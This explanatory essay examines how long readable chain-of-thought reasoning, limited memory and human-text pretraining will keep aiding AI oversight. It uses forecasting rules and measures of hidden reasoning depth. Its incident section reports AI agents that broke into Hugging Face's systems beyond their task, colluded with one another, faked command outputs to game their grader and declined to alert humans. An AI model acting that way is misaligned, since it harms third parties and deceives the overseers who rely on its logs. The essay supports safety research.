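# How long will the features that make today's AI systems safer last?

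## Which features of today's AI systems help safety, and in what sense could they end?

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are programs that produce text one piece at a time and can use that text to run software, search the web or pass work to other copies of themselves. Three features of these systems make them easier for people to oversee. The models do much of their reasoning in readable text, they carry little over from one task to the next, and they first learn how to behave by imitating human writing. Developers adopted these features because they worked, not mainly for safety, and could drop them if something else worked better. Losing these features would matter because developers and government testers already rely on them when they judge whether a system is safe.

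### How developers build and use a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The fixed settings of that arithmetic are the model's weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. A person can't tell what the activations mean just by looking at them.

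Training sets a model's weights in stages. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of mostly human text. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a proof or a quarrel roughly as the people who write such things would. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever led to high scores. In mathematics or programming, the score may depend only on whether the answer is right.

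Since about 2024, developers have used RL to train models that write out a long chain of thought (CoT) before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and the UK government, compares the CoT's role in training to that of the model's activations. In the basic version of this training, nobody grades the CoT directly, and it changes only because some ways of thinking lead to better-scoring answers. So it can contain things that training discourages in a final answer, including an intention to cheat.

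In use, a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the instructions, the model's own reasoning, and any documents or results it has received. When the session ends, the window empties and the weights stay the same. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and adds the output to the window, and the model continues from there. Some agents run for days. The saved record of an agent's reasoning, commands and outputs is called its transcript.

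### What each feature lets an overseer do

Readable reasoning lets an overseer see a plan while the model is still forming it. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the chain of thought and flag or block what looks harmful. Models caught exploiting flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite work suggesting that monitors that can read this reasoning can catch more misbehavior than monitors that see only actions.

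Today's AI systems keep little memory between sessions, so every session starts from the same weights, and an overseer can learn a good deal about other copies by testing one. Most of what does pass between sessions is text, such as a file of notes, which an overseer can read, edit or delete. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), count memory among the main sources of evidence for oversight. In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that this evidence would be weaker if memories were stored as lists of numbers or if weights kept changing after release.

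Because models first learn by imitating human text, an overseer can take their words in the ordinary sense and roughly predict their behavior from how people behave. This early training also helps keep their reasoning readable. A model could in principle use tokens as a private code, but Korbak and colleagues think models mostly don't because pretraining gives them a strong habit of using words as people do. If the influence of human text faded, the chain of thought might remain but become harder to read.

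All three features are contingent, meaning they result from engineering choices that could have been different and could still change. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected capable agents to come from networks that reason entirely in lists of numbers, which would have left overseers with only behaviour to examine. "But we were lucky," he says. A transformer has to route long reasoning through text, as a later section explains, but developers could stop building transformers. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a short companion to the May report, calls text-based reasoning "contingent", along with two properties that are not among the three here: models' limited ability to game tests, and internal representations that people can partly interpret. After 25 expert interviews, the institute's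 team described more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade. Being contingent doesn't mean a feature will end soon, since it could last for decades if the alternatives turn out worse.

### What investigators learned from the agents' reasoning in July 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows in unusual detail how useful readable reasoning is. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into parts of its production systems. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

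OpenAI then let investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts with the chain of thought intact. Nearly all the available evidence was therefore text the agents had written. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Henry (2026) points out in a blog post on the case, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's own mentions any reading of the model's activations.

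Investigators learned a lot about why the agents broke in by reading their reasoning. Many of the agents had concluded that their task was impossible, and the group had already worked out how to produce the correct final answers without solving anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, and they hoped to find out how it worked. METR had AI analysts classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, and understanding it seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, against roughly 30% for finding solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI ran no such check. From a log of commands alone, the break-in would look like an attempt to steal answers to the test, and investigators could hardly have learned that a mistaken belief lay behind the whole campaign.

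Many agents wrote in their transcripts that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One carried on after noting that the attack was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

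In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its staff also searched the chains of thought from past training runs and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. Some agents in training had left notes for themselves in shared storage to serve as memory, and others had found the notes and inferred that they were not the only agents there. This is a caution about the second feature, because agents with little memory of their own can store information elsewhere. In this case, investigators could still read the notes afterwards because they were in text.

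The evidence had several weak points. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, agents had falsified the recorded output of some of their commands. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not exclude subtler ones. Yet the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chain of thought, and one openly celebrated in its reasoning that a faked output had worked. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the two describe different logs or different periods.

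The volume of transcripts caused more trouble than forgery. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credit. These AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The analysts were also copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving humans depends on this analysis, so I would give it less weight than the findings about motive, which are supported by many explicit statements from the agents themselves.

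None of this reading happened in time. OpenAI has since deployed monitoring that reads chains of thought as they appear, and estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is the company's own and was made with hindsight, but it is consistent with the transcripts, in which agents discuss their plans openly and at length.

### Legible reasoning and faithful reasoning

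Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what drives the model's answer. It can be one without the other. A model might take its answer from a hint in the question and then write out a clear derivation that never mentions the hint, which is legible but unfaithful. Or it might track its real computation in a shorthand that nobody else can follow, which is faithful but illegible. The Hugging Face transcripts are a little like shorthand, with clipped wording and many private labels, and METR marks passages whose meaning its investigators could only guess.

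Faithfulness is the harder property to check, because an observer rarely has independent knowledge of what caused an answer. A more practical substitute is *coverage*, which is whether the text includes the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring it alongside legibility. Overseers ultimately want monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways to lose it: the text omits the relevant information, the text includes it but readers can't understand it, or the text is clear and the monitor misjudges it anyway. METR's over-charitable AI analysts are an example of the third.

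Models already often leave relevant reasoning out of their chain of thought. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models often did not reason about the cheating there. By contrast, METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes catching cheating with simple monitoring of the chain of thought, which showed that the models knew they were acting against users' intentions. Korbak thinks people overstate the case against faithfulness, because researchers often study tasks that a model can do without writing anything down. That is a fair reply for something like the July attack, which took days of planning that a model could hardly have done without writing it down, but it is less reassuring for a quick shortcut in a single piece of code.

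### Two ways for a feature to end

A feature could end in two senses. The leading models could lose it, even if older or smaller ones still have it. Readable reasoning would end in this sense if the best models did their extended thinking in activations and wrote only their conclusions. A feature could also become unable to support the safety assurances that depend on it, and this may happen long before the leading models lose it.

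A developer might argue that a model is safe to deploy because it could not carry out a catastrophic plan without writing the plan down, where a monitor would catch it. Developers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out two requirements for such a case. The models must keep a chain of thought that monitors can use, and tests must show that they lack dangerous capabilities when they reason without one. A model that became good enough at reasoning without a chain of thought would break the argument, but it would still write clear English, and a person reading the transcripts would see no difference.

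The other features could also remain in place after they stop helping safety. Memory might stay in text but grow to millions of words per agent, so that nobody reads it and a test on a fresh copy of the agent no longer predicts what a long-running one will do. Pretraining on human text might remain the first stage of training long after RL has changed behaviour so much that comparisons with people are misleading.

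Occasionally, the assurance could instead outlast the feature that provided it. The same roadmap mentions training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text that monitors can use. If the translation were trustworthy, it would preserve some of the assurance that readable reasoning provides. Nobody can yet count on that, and AISI judges that newer oversight methods are not mature enough to make up for the expected losses.

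Developers, at least, can fairly easily notice when a feature disappears, since someone has to build the new kind of model. If the feature remains but stops helping safety, people will notice only if they measure the right thing, such as how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. AISI warns that developers do not routinely track many of these properties, and Taylor recommends including forecasts of them in risk assessments so that safety arguments do not "silently expire".

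## What does a feature's age say about how long it will last?

Anyone who follows Taylor's advice and puts a forecast into a risk assessment needs a starting estimate. The quickest way to get one is to assume that a practice will probably last about as long again as it already has, so one that has lasted two years will probably last about two more. This rule, known as the Lindy effect or Lindy's law, gives a prior, meaning an estimate made before looking at more specific evidence. For readable reasoning, though, it can give a median anywhere from ten months to nearly ten years, depending on which start date you choose and what you count.

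### From a delicatessen to a forecasting rule

The Lindy effect is the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to talk about the business. In a 1964 article in *The New Republic*, Albert Goldman reported the folklore there that a comedian has a limited stock of material and too much television uses it up, so a weekly show would shorten a career. This is nearly the opposite of the modern rule, and Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, doubts that Goldman was describing the same principle. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave the name its present meaning in 1982, when he wrote that a person's collected works will on average "continue for an equal additional amount". Nassim Taleb, in *Antifragile* (2012), extended the rule to anything without a natural limit on its life. By Taleb's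 account, a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives another decade, for another fifty after that.

J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, arrived at a similar rule on his own. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If it did, the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which estimates with 95% confidence that the human species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total.

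In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in two essays. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is about how long AI capabilities will keep climbing. Alexander prefers forecasts that model factors such as data centers and algorithms, but offers Lindy's law as the default for anyone who rejects such models. If the climb began in 2019, the law gives it another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is more relevant here because a new kind of AI system could end readable reasoning. The transformer was nine years old, so Alexander expects an equally important invention in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three.

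### Gott's rule and hazard rates

Suppose something lasts for a total time T and an observer comes across it at a random moment. Let u be the fraction of its life that is already over. Every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The future will be more than k times as long as the past if (1 − u)/u > k, which rearranges to u < 1/(1 + k), and the chance of that is just 1/(1 + k). So:

P(future > k × past) = 1/(1 + k)

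With k = 1, the formula gives a one-half chance of lasting at least as long again, so the median remaining lifetime equals the current age. The chance of lasting at least another third of the current age (k = 1/3) is three quarters, and the chance of lasting at least another three times the current age (k = 3) is one quarter. Gott used these last two values of k to get his range for the Berlin Wall.

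Caves showed that this argument works only for an observer who doesn't know how old the thing is. An observer who knows the age should start from prior beliefs about total lifespans, rule out those the thing has already outlived, and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In one of Caves's examples, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that it has run for 20. Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, even though the prisoner has exactly ten. It also gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs, all over ten years old, that the dog would not live to twice its current age, but Gott declined. In a 2008 sequel, also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves reported that the dogs had died and that he would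 have won every bet.

Caves accepted that Gott's rule follows if the prior for a thing's total lifespan T falls off as 1/T², which is the right prior for someone who can't identify any time scale for the thing. But he thought a time scale is easy to find for most human institutions and inventions, and that is true of AI too. A company that wants its models to reason differently has to train and release new ones, which takes months. Yet Gott's rule gives a practice that is 27 months old a 2.5% chance of ending within three weeks.

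Ord derives the same formula without assuming a random visit. His derivation uses the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has not ended yet. Suppose the hazard rate h is constant but unknown, and every value from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely. The chance of surviving to age t is then the average of e^(−ht) over those values, which is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), or about 1/(Kt) for large t. Dividing the chance of reaching age a + x by the chance of reaching age a gives a/(a + x), which is Gott's rule with k = x/a.

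In this derivation, the thing never gets sturdier. An observer who sees it survive learns only that the high hazard rates were probably wrong. Taleb took long survival as a sign of growing robustness, but Ord's result shows that it needn't be. Readable reasoning could seem more likely to last with each year it survives, without becoming any harder to remove.

Gott's rule is equivalent to a hazard rate of 1/t at age t. The hazard is 0.5 per year for a two-year-old practice and 0.05 for a twenty-year-old one. More generally, the hazard can be α/t, where α is a constant. The chance of surviving from age a to age a + x is then (a/(a + x))^α, which means that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution.

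The value of α depends on whether "about as long again" refers to the average or the median, and writers on the subject often switch between the two. Mandelbrot and Taleb wrote about averages. Suppose the average remaining life is always p times the age. If S(t) is the chance of surviving to age t, then the area under S beyond t equals p × t × S(t). Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives a hazard of (1 + 1/p)/t, so if the average remaining life equals the age, p is 1 and α is 2. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, gives a version of this argument and credits it to Iddo Eliazar.

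With α = 2, the average remaining life equals the age, but the median is much shorter because a few very long lives pull the average up. Setting (1/(1 + m))² = 1/2 gives m = √2 − 1, so the median is only 0.41 times the age. For the median to equal the age, α has to be 1, and then the average is infinite. Ord points out that the median and the average therefore can't both equal the age. A 27-month-old feature, for example, has a median of 27 more months with α = 1 and 11 with α = 2. Alexander writes that a process will last "on average" as long again, but his 22% comes from α = 1, where the average is infinite. With α = 2 it would be 40%.

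### Readable reasoning from three starting dates

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning, in September 2024, about 27 months ago. By Gott's rule, the median remaining life of readable reasoning is 27 months, with a 50% chance that it ends between 9 and 81 months from now and a 69% chance (27/39) that it lasts another year.

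The feature's age could also reasonably be counted from before September 2024. In January 2022, researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers from an ordinary language model by showing it worked examples with the steps written out. A transformer's dependence on text for long reasoning goes back to its design, which dates from June 2017.

| Clock starts with | Age | Median remaining | Middle 50% | Chance of another year | Chance of another five years |
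|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 27 months | 27 months | 9 to 81 months | 69% | 31% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (January 2022) | 59 months | 59 months | 20 to 177 months | 83% | 50% |
| The transformer (June 2017) | 114 months | 114 months | 38 to 342 months | 90% | 66% |

The median changes by a factor of four depending on the start date, and the formula doesn't determine which date to use. Davidson (2021) gives a way to choose in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that estimated when AI would match people at nearly every cognitive task. Davidson starts the clock at the point before which an event's absence is very weak evidence about its chances afterwards, so the right date depends on what would end the feature. Suppose the threat is a new architecture that can reason at length without text. Researchers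 have had the chance to replace the transformer since 2017, so its survival is real evidence that it will last. But the years before 2024 count for little if the threat is that reinforcement learning gradually makes the written reasoning less informative, because developers were hardly training long chains of thought that way before then.

The other two features show the same weakness in a different way. For roughly as long as transformers have existed, large language models have learned first from human text and have started each session from the same weights. By this rule, both features should therefore last about nine and a half more years. That estimate would be the same regardless of what anyone discovered about memory systems or training data.

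### Counting research effort instead of months

Months may be the wrong unit for a feature's age, because a design is more likely to be replaced in a year when ten thousand people are looking for a better one than in a year when a hundred are. Davidson tried several units when he forecast human-level AI. He counted each year, each fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or each such increase in computing power as one more attempt that could have succeeded. His central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. The last two were higher because researcher-years and computing power were growing fast, so the next fifteen years held far more attempts than the previous fifteen.

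The same change can be made for readable reasoning. Assume, for illustration, that research effort doubles every year. Alexander does say that the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented for a scientific field. Over the 27 months (2.25 years) since o1-preview, the effort spent is proportional to 2^2.25 − 1, or about 3.76. Under Gott's rule, the median remaining lifetime is now the time it takes for total effort to double, which is only about 10 months. The chance of another year falls from 69% to about 44%, and the middle half of the probability runs from 4 to 21 months instead of 9 to 81.

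Counting effort also makes the starting date almost irrelevant. The median remaining lifetime is 12 months counting from the transformer and 10 months counting from o1-preview, because when effort doubles steadily, most of it is recent. The estimate now depends mainly on the growth rate. If effort doubles every two years, the median from o1-preview is about 15 months and the chance of lasting another year is 57%.

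The Lindy effect has more or less disappeared, because once a feature is several doublings old, its median remaining life is about one doubling period, however long it has already lasted. Ord's mathematics gives a similar result. Uncertainty about the size of the hazard produces a Lindy effect when the hazard is constant or rises as a power of time, but not when it rises exponentially.

These shorter figures are probably too pessimistic, because they include all research, and not all of it threatens the feature. Much of the effort since 2024 has gone into improving models that reason in text, which helps entrench them. Only effort spent on alternatives should count, and it may be growing faster or slower than the field as a whole.

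### How the rule does in tests

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the rule on bathing machines, the roofed carts in which bathers used to change at the seaside. The machines lasted about 185 years, from the earliest evidence of them, an engraving from 1735, until they had almost vanished by the early 1920s. The post predicts their total lifespan from each of those years and counts a prediction as correct if it is within 25% of the true lifespan. Assuming that the machines were always halfway through their life gave correct predictions only from 1805 to 1851, a quarter of the time. The best multiplier, a total lifespan of 125% of the current age, was right 40% of the time, and it was wrong in the year the machines disappeared.

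The post concludes that the rule is usually wrong, but the exercise doesn't refute it, because the result would be the same for anything with a beginning and an end. "Halfway" is within 25% of the truth when between 37.5% and 62.5% of a life has elapsed. That range is a quarter of any life, so Gott's rule itself implies that "halfway" will be that close only a quarter of the time. The exercise does show how little accuracy to expect, and that the rule gives no warning of the end. In 1920, it would have given bathing machines an even chance of lasting another 185 years.

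Gott's own tests look much better. Ord reports that 44 plays were running on and off Broadway when the *Nature* paper appeared, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the 95% range. Gott's *Space Longevity* gives a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, with one case still open. But Gott picked these groups without regard to age, and about 95% of the members of such a group have to be in the middle 95% of their lives. Ord shows that the rule would pass the same kind of test on human lifespans, even though it is absurd for individuals. Half its estimates are too high, half are too low, and most are far off. Ord therefore calls the rule well calibrated but often inaccurate, and a forecast for one feature of AI needs to be accurate.

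People ask how long readable reasoning will last because they have specific reasons to fear losing it, so the moment of asking isn't random either. That alone makes an early end somewhat more likely than the rule implies.

The answer also depends on the reference class, the set of things we compare the feature with. Ord notes that radioactive isotopes as a whole follow a Lindy pattern, because the unstable ones decay and leave the stable ones behind, but no single isotope does. A survey of all technical practices might likewise show hazard falling with age even if the hazard for readable reasoning is constant or rising. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) describes a common pattern in which innovations fail at a high rate early on and then persist once many people have adopted them, and readable reasoning is already widely adopted. But *Not All Memories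 Age the Same* (2026), which studies how long stored facts stay current in databases, finds that the best-fitting curve has a hazard that first rises to a peak and then falls for most of the observed range. We can't tell from a feature's age in months alone whether it is before or after such a peak.

If a type of event has happened several times, the record of all of them is more useful than the age of one. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the chance of no further event in the next t years as (1 + t/T)^(−S), where S events have occurred over the past T years, counting from the first event. With one event, this is Gott's rule. Alexander lists four landmarks since 2010 on the way to modern language models: deep learning, the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback, and long reasoning. With S = 4 and T = 16, the formula gives a median of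 three years until the next landmark and a 22% chance of one within a year.

That is far sooner than the nine years Alexander gets from the transformer alone. But the two most recent landmarks on the list improved transformers rather than replacing them, and one of them made readable reasoning so important. A landmark doesn't necessarily end a feature, and none has yet ended readable reasoning. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their rule makes events seem too likely when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

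### When a rival ends the feature

Developers will most likely stop using readable reasoning when something else works better, and the age of the current method is weak evidence of how close its rivals are to overtaking it. Alexander's other essay mentions the airspeed record, which went through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it neared its physical limits and another replaced it. An engineer who wanted to know how long propellers would hold the record needed to look at jet engines rather than at propellers' decades of success.

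Alexander calls the Lindy estimate "a useful upper bound" on the wait for the next paradigm, because more researchers, and soon AI systems doing research, should speed up progress. That is a reasonable argument for a shorter wait, but "upper bound" is too strong. Nine years is a median, so the rule gives a 50% chance that the wait will be longer. The estimate also covers only the time until someone invents a new paradigm, and leading models would keep their readable reasoning until developers adopted it.

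The same essay's argument about adoption points the other way. Alexander writes that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing something new while language models keep turning more computing power into better results. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying existing alternatives and then scale up whichever worked. If that is right, the hazard stays low while the current method keeps improving and then jumps, rather than declining smoothly with age. Someone who watched only the feature's age would grow steadily more confident that it would last, until the jump.

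### Adjusting the hazard for evidence

The age-based estimate provides a baseline that can be adjusted using evidence. John D. Cook gives a short derivation of the Pareto version in his blog post *The Lindy effect* (2012). He adds that the estimate holds only for someone who knows nothing except that the technology has survived. Anyone with evidence that the technology is in decline has to take that into account.

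A hazard rate is fairly simple to adjust for what is known about a feature. Gott's hazard is 1/t, where t is the feature's age. Readable reasoning is 27 months old, counting from o1-preview's release, so Gott's hazard for it is now 1/27, or about 3.7% per month. We can multiply this by r, which is how many times more likely the feature is to end, given what is known about it, than an unfamiliar practice of the same age. The hazard becomes r/t, so r replaces α in the Pareto formula, and the chance that readable reasoning lasts another year is (27/39)^r.

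| Evidence multiplies the hazard by | Median remaining | Chance of another year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 81 months | 83% |
| 1 | 27 months | 69% |
| 2 | 11 months | 48% |
| 4 | 5 months | 23% |

The multiplier r is lower when rivals haven't overcome a technical obstacle, switching costs are high, or developers have credibly committed to keeping the feature. It is higher when a rival matches the best models at a similar cost or measurements show that the feature is already weakening. Choosing r is a matter of judgment, and two people can look at the same experiment and disagree by a factor of two. In the table, going from r = 1 to r = 2 lowers the chance that the feature lasts another year by about 21 percentage points.

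Some evidence is about timing and can't be expressed as a single multiplier. Suppose, for illustration, that no leading developer could train and release a replacement within six months. The hazard would then be close to zero for those months. If the baseline applies afterwards, the chance that the feature lasts another year is 33/39, or 85%, instead of 69%.

If a feature can end in several ways, the hazards add up. A 2% monthly chance that a new architecture displaces readable reasoning and a 3% monthly chance that training ruins it add up to roughly 5%. But the age-based hazard already covers every possible cause, known or unknown, so adding a separate estimate for one cause would count that cause twice. It is safer to estimate the well-understood causes directly and keep a smaller age-based hazard for the rest. As understanding improves, the feature's age matters less. Ord compares this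 to human mortality, where anyone who has seen a life table learns almost nothing more about the shape of the hazard from one person's survival.

All of this assumes we know the feature still exists. Anyone can check that the leading models still write out their reasoning. But if nobody has established that this reasoning can still support a safety case, we have no confirmed age for its usefulness in safety cases to put into the formula.

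## Why do models reason in readable text, and could a new architecture end that?

Models reason in readable text largely because of how a transformer moves information. After the last layer, only the chosen token goes back to the first layer, so a model that needs to reason for longer than one pass through its layers has to write something down. Researchers know how to build models without this restriction. By 2026 they had trained some of them on trillions of tokens, and in September a news report said that OpenAI had used a mild form of the idea in its best model.

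### Why long reasoning has to go through text

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model would have to plan ahead to cause the harms that worry safety researchers most, such as sabotaging a company's work or copying its own weights to an outside computer without anyone noticing. They said that planning needs working memory, a place to keep intermediate results and build on them.

A transformer has little working memory of its own. At each layer, a mechanism called attention retrieves information about earlier tokens, but only what the layers below have computed. Information can therefore move to higher layers and later tokens, but not to lower layers. If the 80th layer computes a useful result, the 81st layer can use it for every later token, but the 10th layer can't. Late layers can pass information back to early ones only through the token that the model picks, which becomes part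 of the next input.

So any chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must pass through written tokens somewhere. This applies only to serial reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer can do a huge number of computations at once within a layer, so a task that splits into independent parts may need very little writing.

A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs a million layer-steps in sequence (10,000 × 100), because each token has to wait for the previous one. But at most 100 of those steps can follow one another without going through text. Using attention to jump to later tokens doesn't raise this limit, because every jump also uses up a layer. Running every layer twice before choosing each token would raise it to 200. If the model could feed its final activations back into the first layer without restriction,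 there would be no fixed limit, and all million steps could run without going through text.

The architecture guarantees only that some information passes through the text, not that a person can understand it. Korbak and colleagues attribute the text's readability to the habits of ordinary language that models pick up in pretraining. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property, meaning that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can read this chain of thought by default.

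### Having to write and tending to write

Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. A model that can add two three-digit numbers in one pass through its layers will often show the working anyway. Korbak and colleagues call this the propensity to think out loud, and distinguish it from necessity, which comes from the architecture.

If a model cannot carry out a certain plan without writing it down, a clean transcript is evidence that there was no such plan. A monitor may still catch a good deal of misbehavior when the model merely tends to write its plans down, but a clean transcript then proves little. The safety cases in the first section depend on the model having to write its plans down. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from that necessity and how much from the tendency.

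A new architecture would directly reduce a model's need to reason in readable text, but it might not change the model's habit of doing so. The model might then keep writing long, sensible explanations that no longer supported a safety case.

Even an ordinary transformer doesn't have to write out all of its reasoning. The part that appears in text may be harmless, while the incriminating part is short enough to happen inside the layers. Some harmful acts require little reasoning in the first place. A model can also learn to use the same layers better. Researchers have trained models to combine several written steps into a single forward pass (one trip through the layers), which shortens the text without changing the architecture.

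### Measuring how far a model can go between words

Counting layers is a rough way to compare designs, since engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a better-defined measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step. To find it, they rewrite the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and count the operations on the longest path between one readable point and the next.

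Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding up n numbers takes only about log₂ n steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, until one number is left. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two steps and applies the function, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3, so the network's total depth is 9.

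Real models are far deeper, but their depth grows slowly. For Google's Gemma 3 family, the hand-calculated upper bounds run from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so 27 times as many weights bring only 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

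depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in each token's internal state, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 100 layers, 16,384 values per token and a context of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300. Doubling d to 32,768 raises the depth by about 4%, while running every layer twice doubles the depth. Developers can therefore make a transformer much larger without giving it much more room for hidden serial reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, and none of these models that write a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000.

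Other designs change the picture completely. Applied to the example of 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, the two papers' results come out roughly like this:

| Design | Longest run of layer-steps without text |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100 |
| Every layer runs twice | 200 |
| Classic recurrent blocks replace attention | 10,100 |
| Final activations return to the first layer at every token | 1,000,000 |
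| Opaque memory persists between sessions | No fixed limit |

Classic recurrent blocks pass a hidden state from each token to the next, so a path can take 10,000 steps across tokens as well as 100 up through layers. Some newer designs look recurrent but are much less worrying. Mamba, for example, usually passes a hidden state along, but a mathematically equivalent calculation handles all the tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. Sheffield and colleagues consider the recent Chinese model Kimi-K3 similar and find its extra depth somewhat concerning.

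All these figures depend on which points count as readable, and opinions on that can differ widely. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a block of text by refining it over many passes, carrying both draft tokens and a set of internal vectors from each pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if nobody can interpret what it carries between passes, and at 1.1 times if somebody can.

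Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases with a rule that anyone can apply before training begins. A point counts as readable if the model first learned from human material what to output there, training has not added outputs with no human meaning, and the developer has not retrained the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. They count DiffusionGemma as deep because its internal vectors fail this test. The rule deliberately ignores how clear the text is. If reinforcement learning turned a transformer's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth would stay the same. The measure is therefore good for spotting a dangerous architecture, but it can't show that a model with a safe architecture is readable.

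### Coconut and recurrent depth

Latent reasoning, which critics often call neuralese, is extended reasoning in a model's activations instead of in words. A simple way to get it is to feed the last layer's activations straight back into the first layer as the next input, without first turning them into a token. Hao and colleagues at Meta published a design that does this, called Coconut, in December 2024. They made such models by training an ordinary language model further. Sheffield and colleagues call scaled-up versions of Coconut a standard example of high opaque depth, since 1,000 such steps would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

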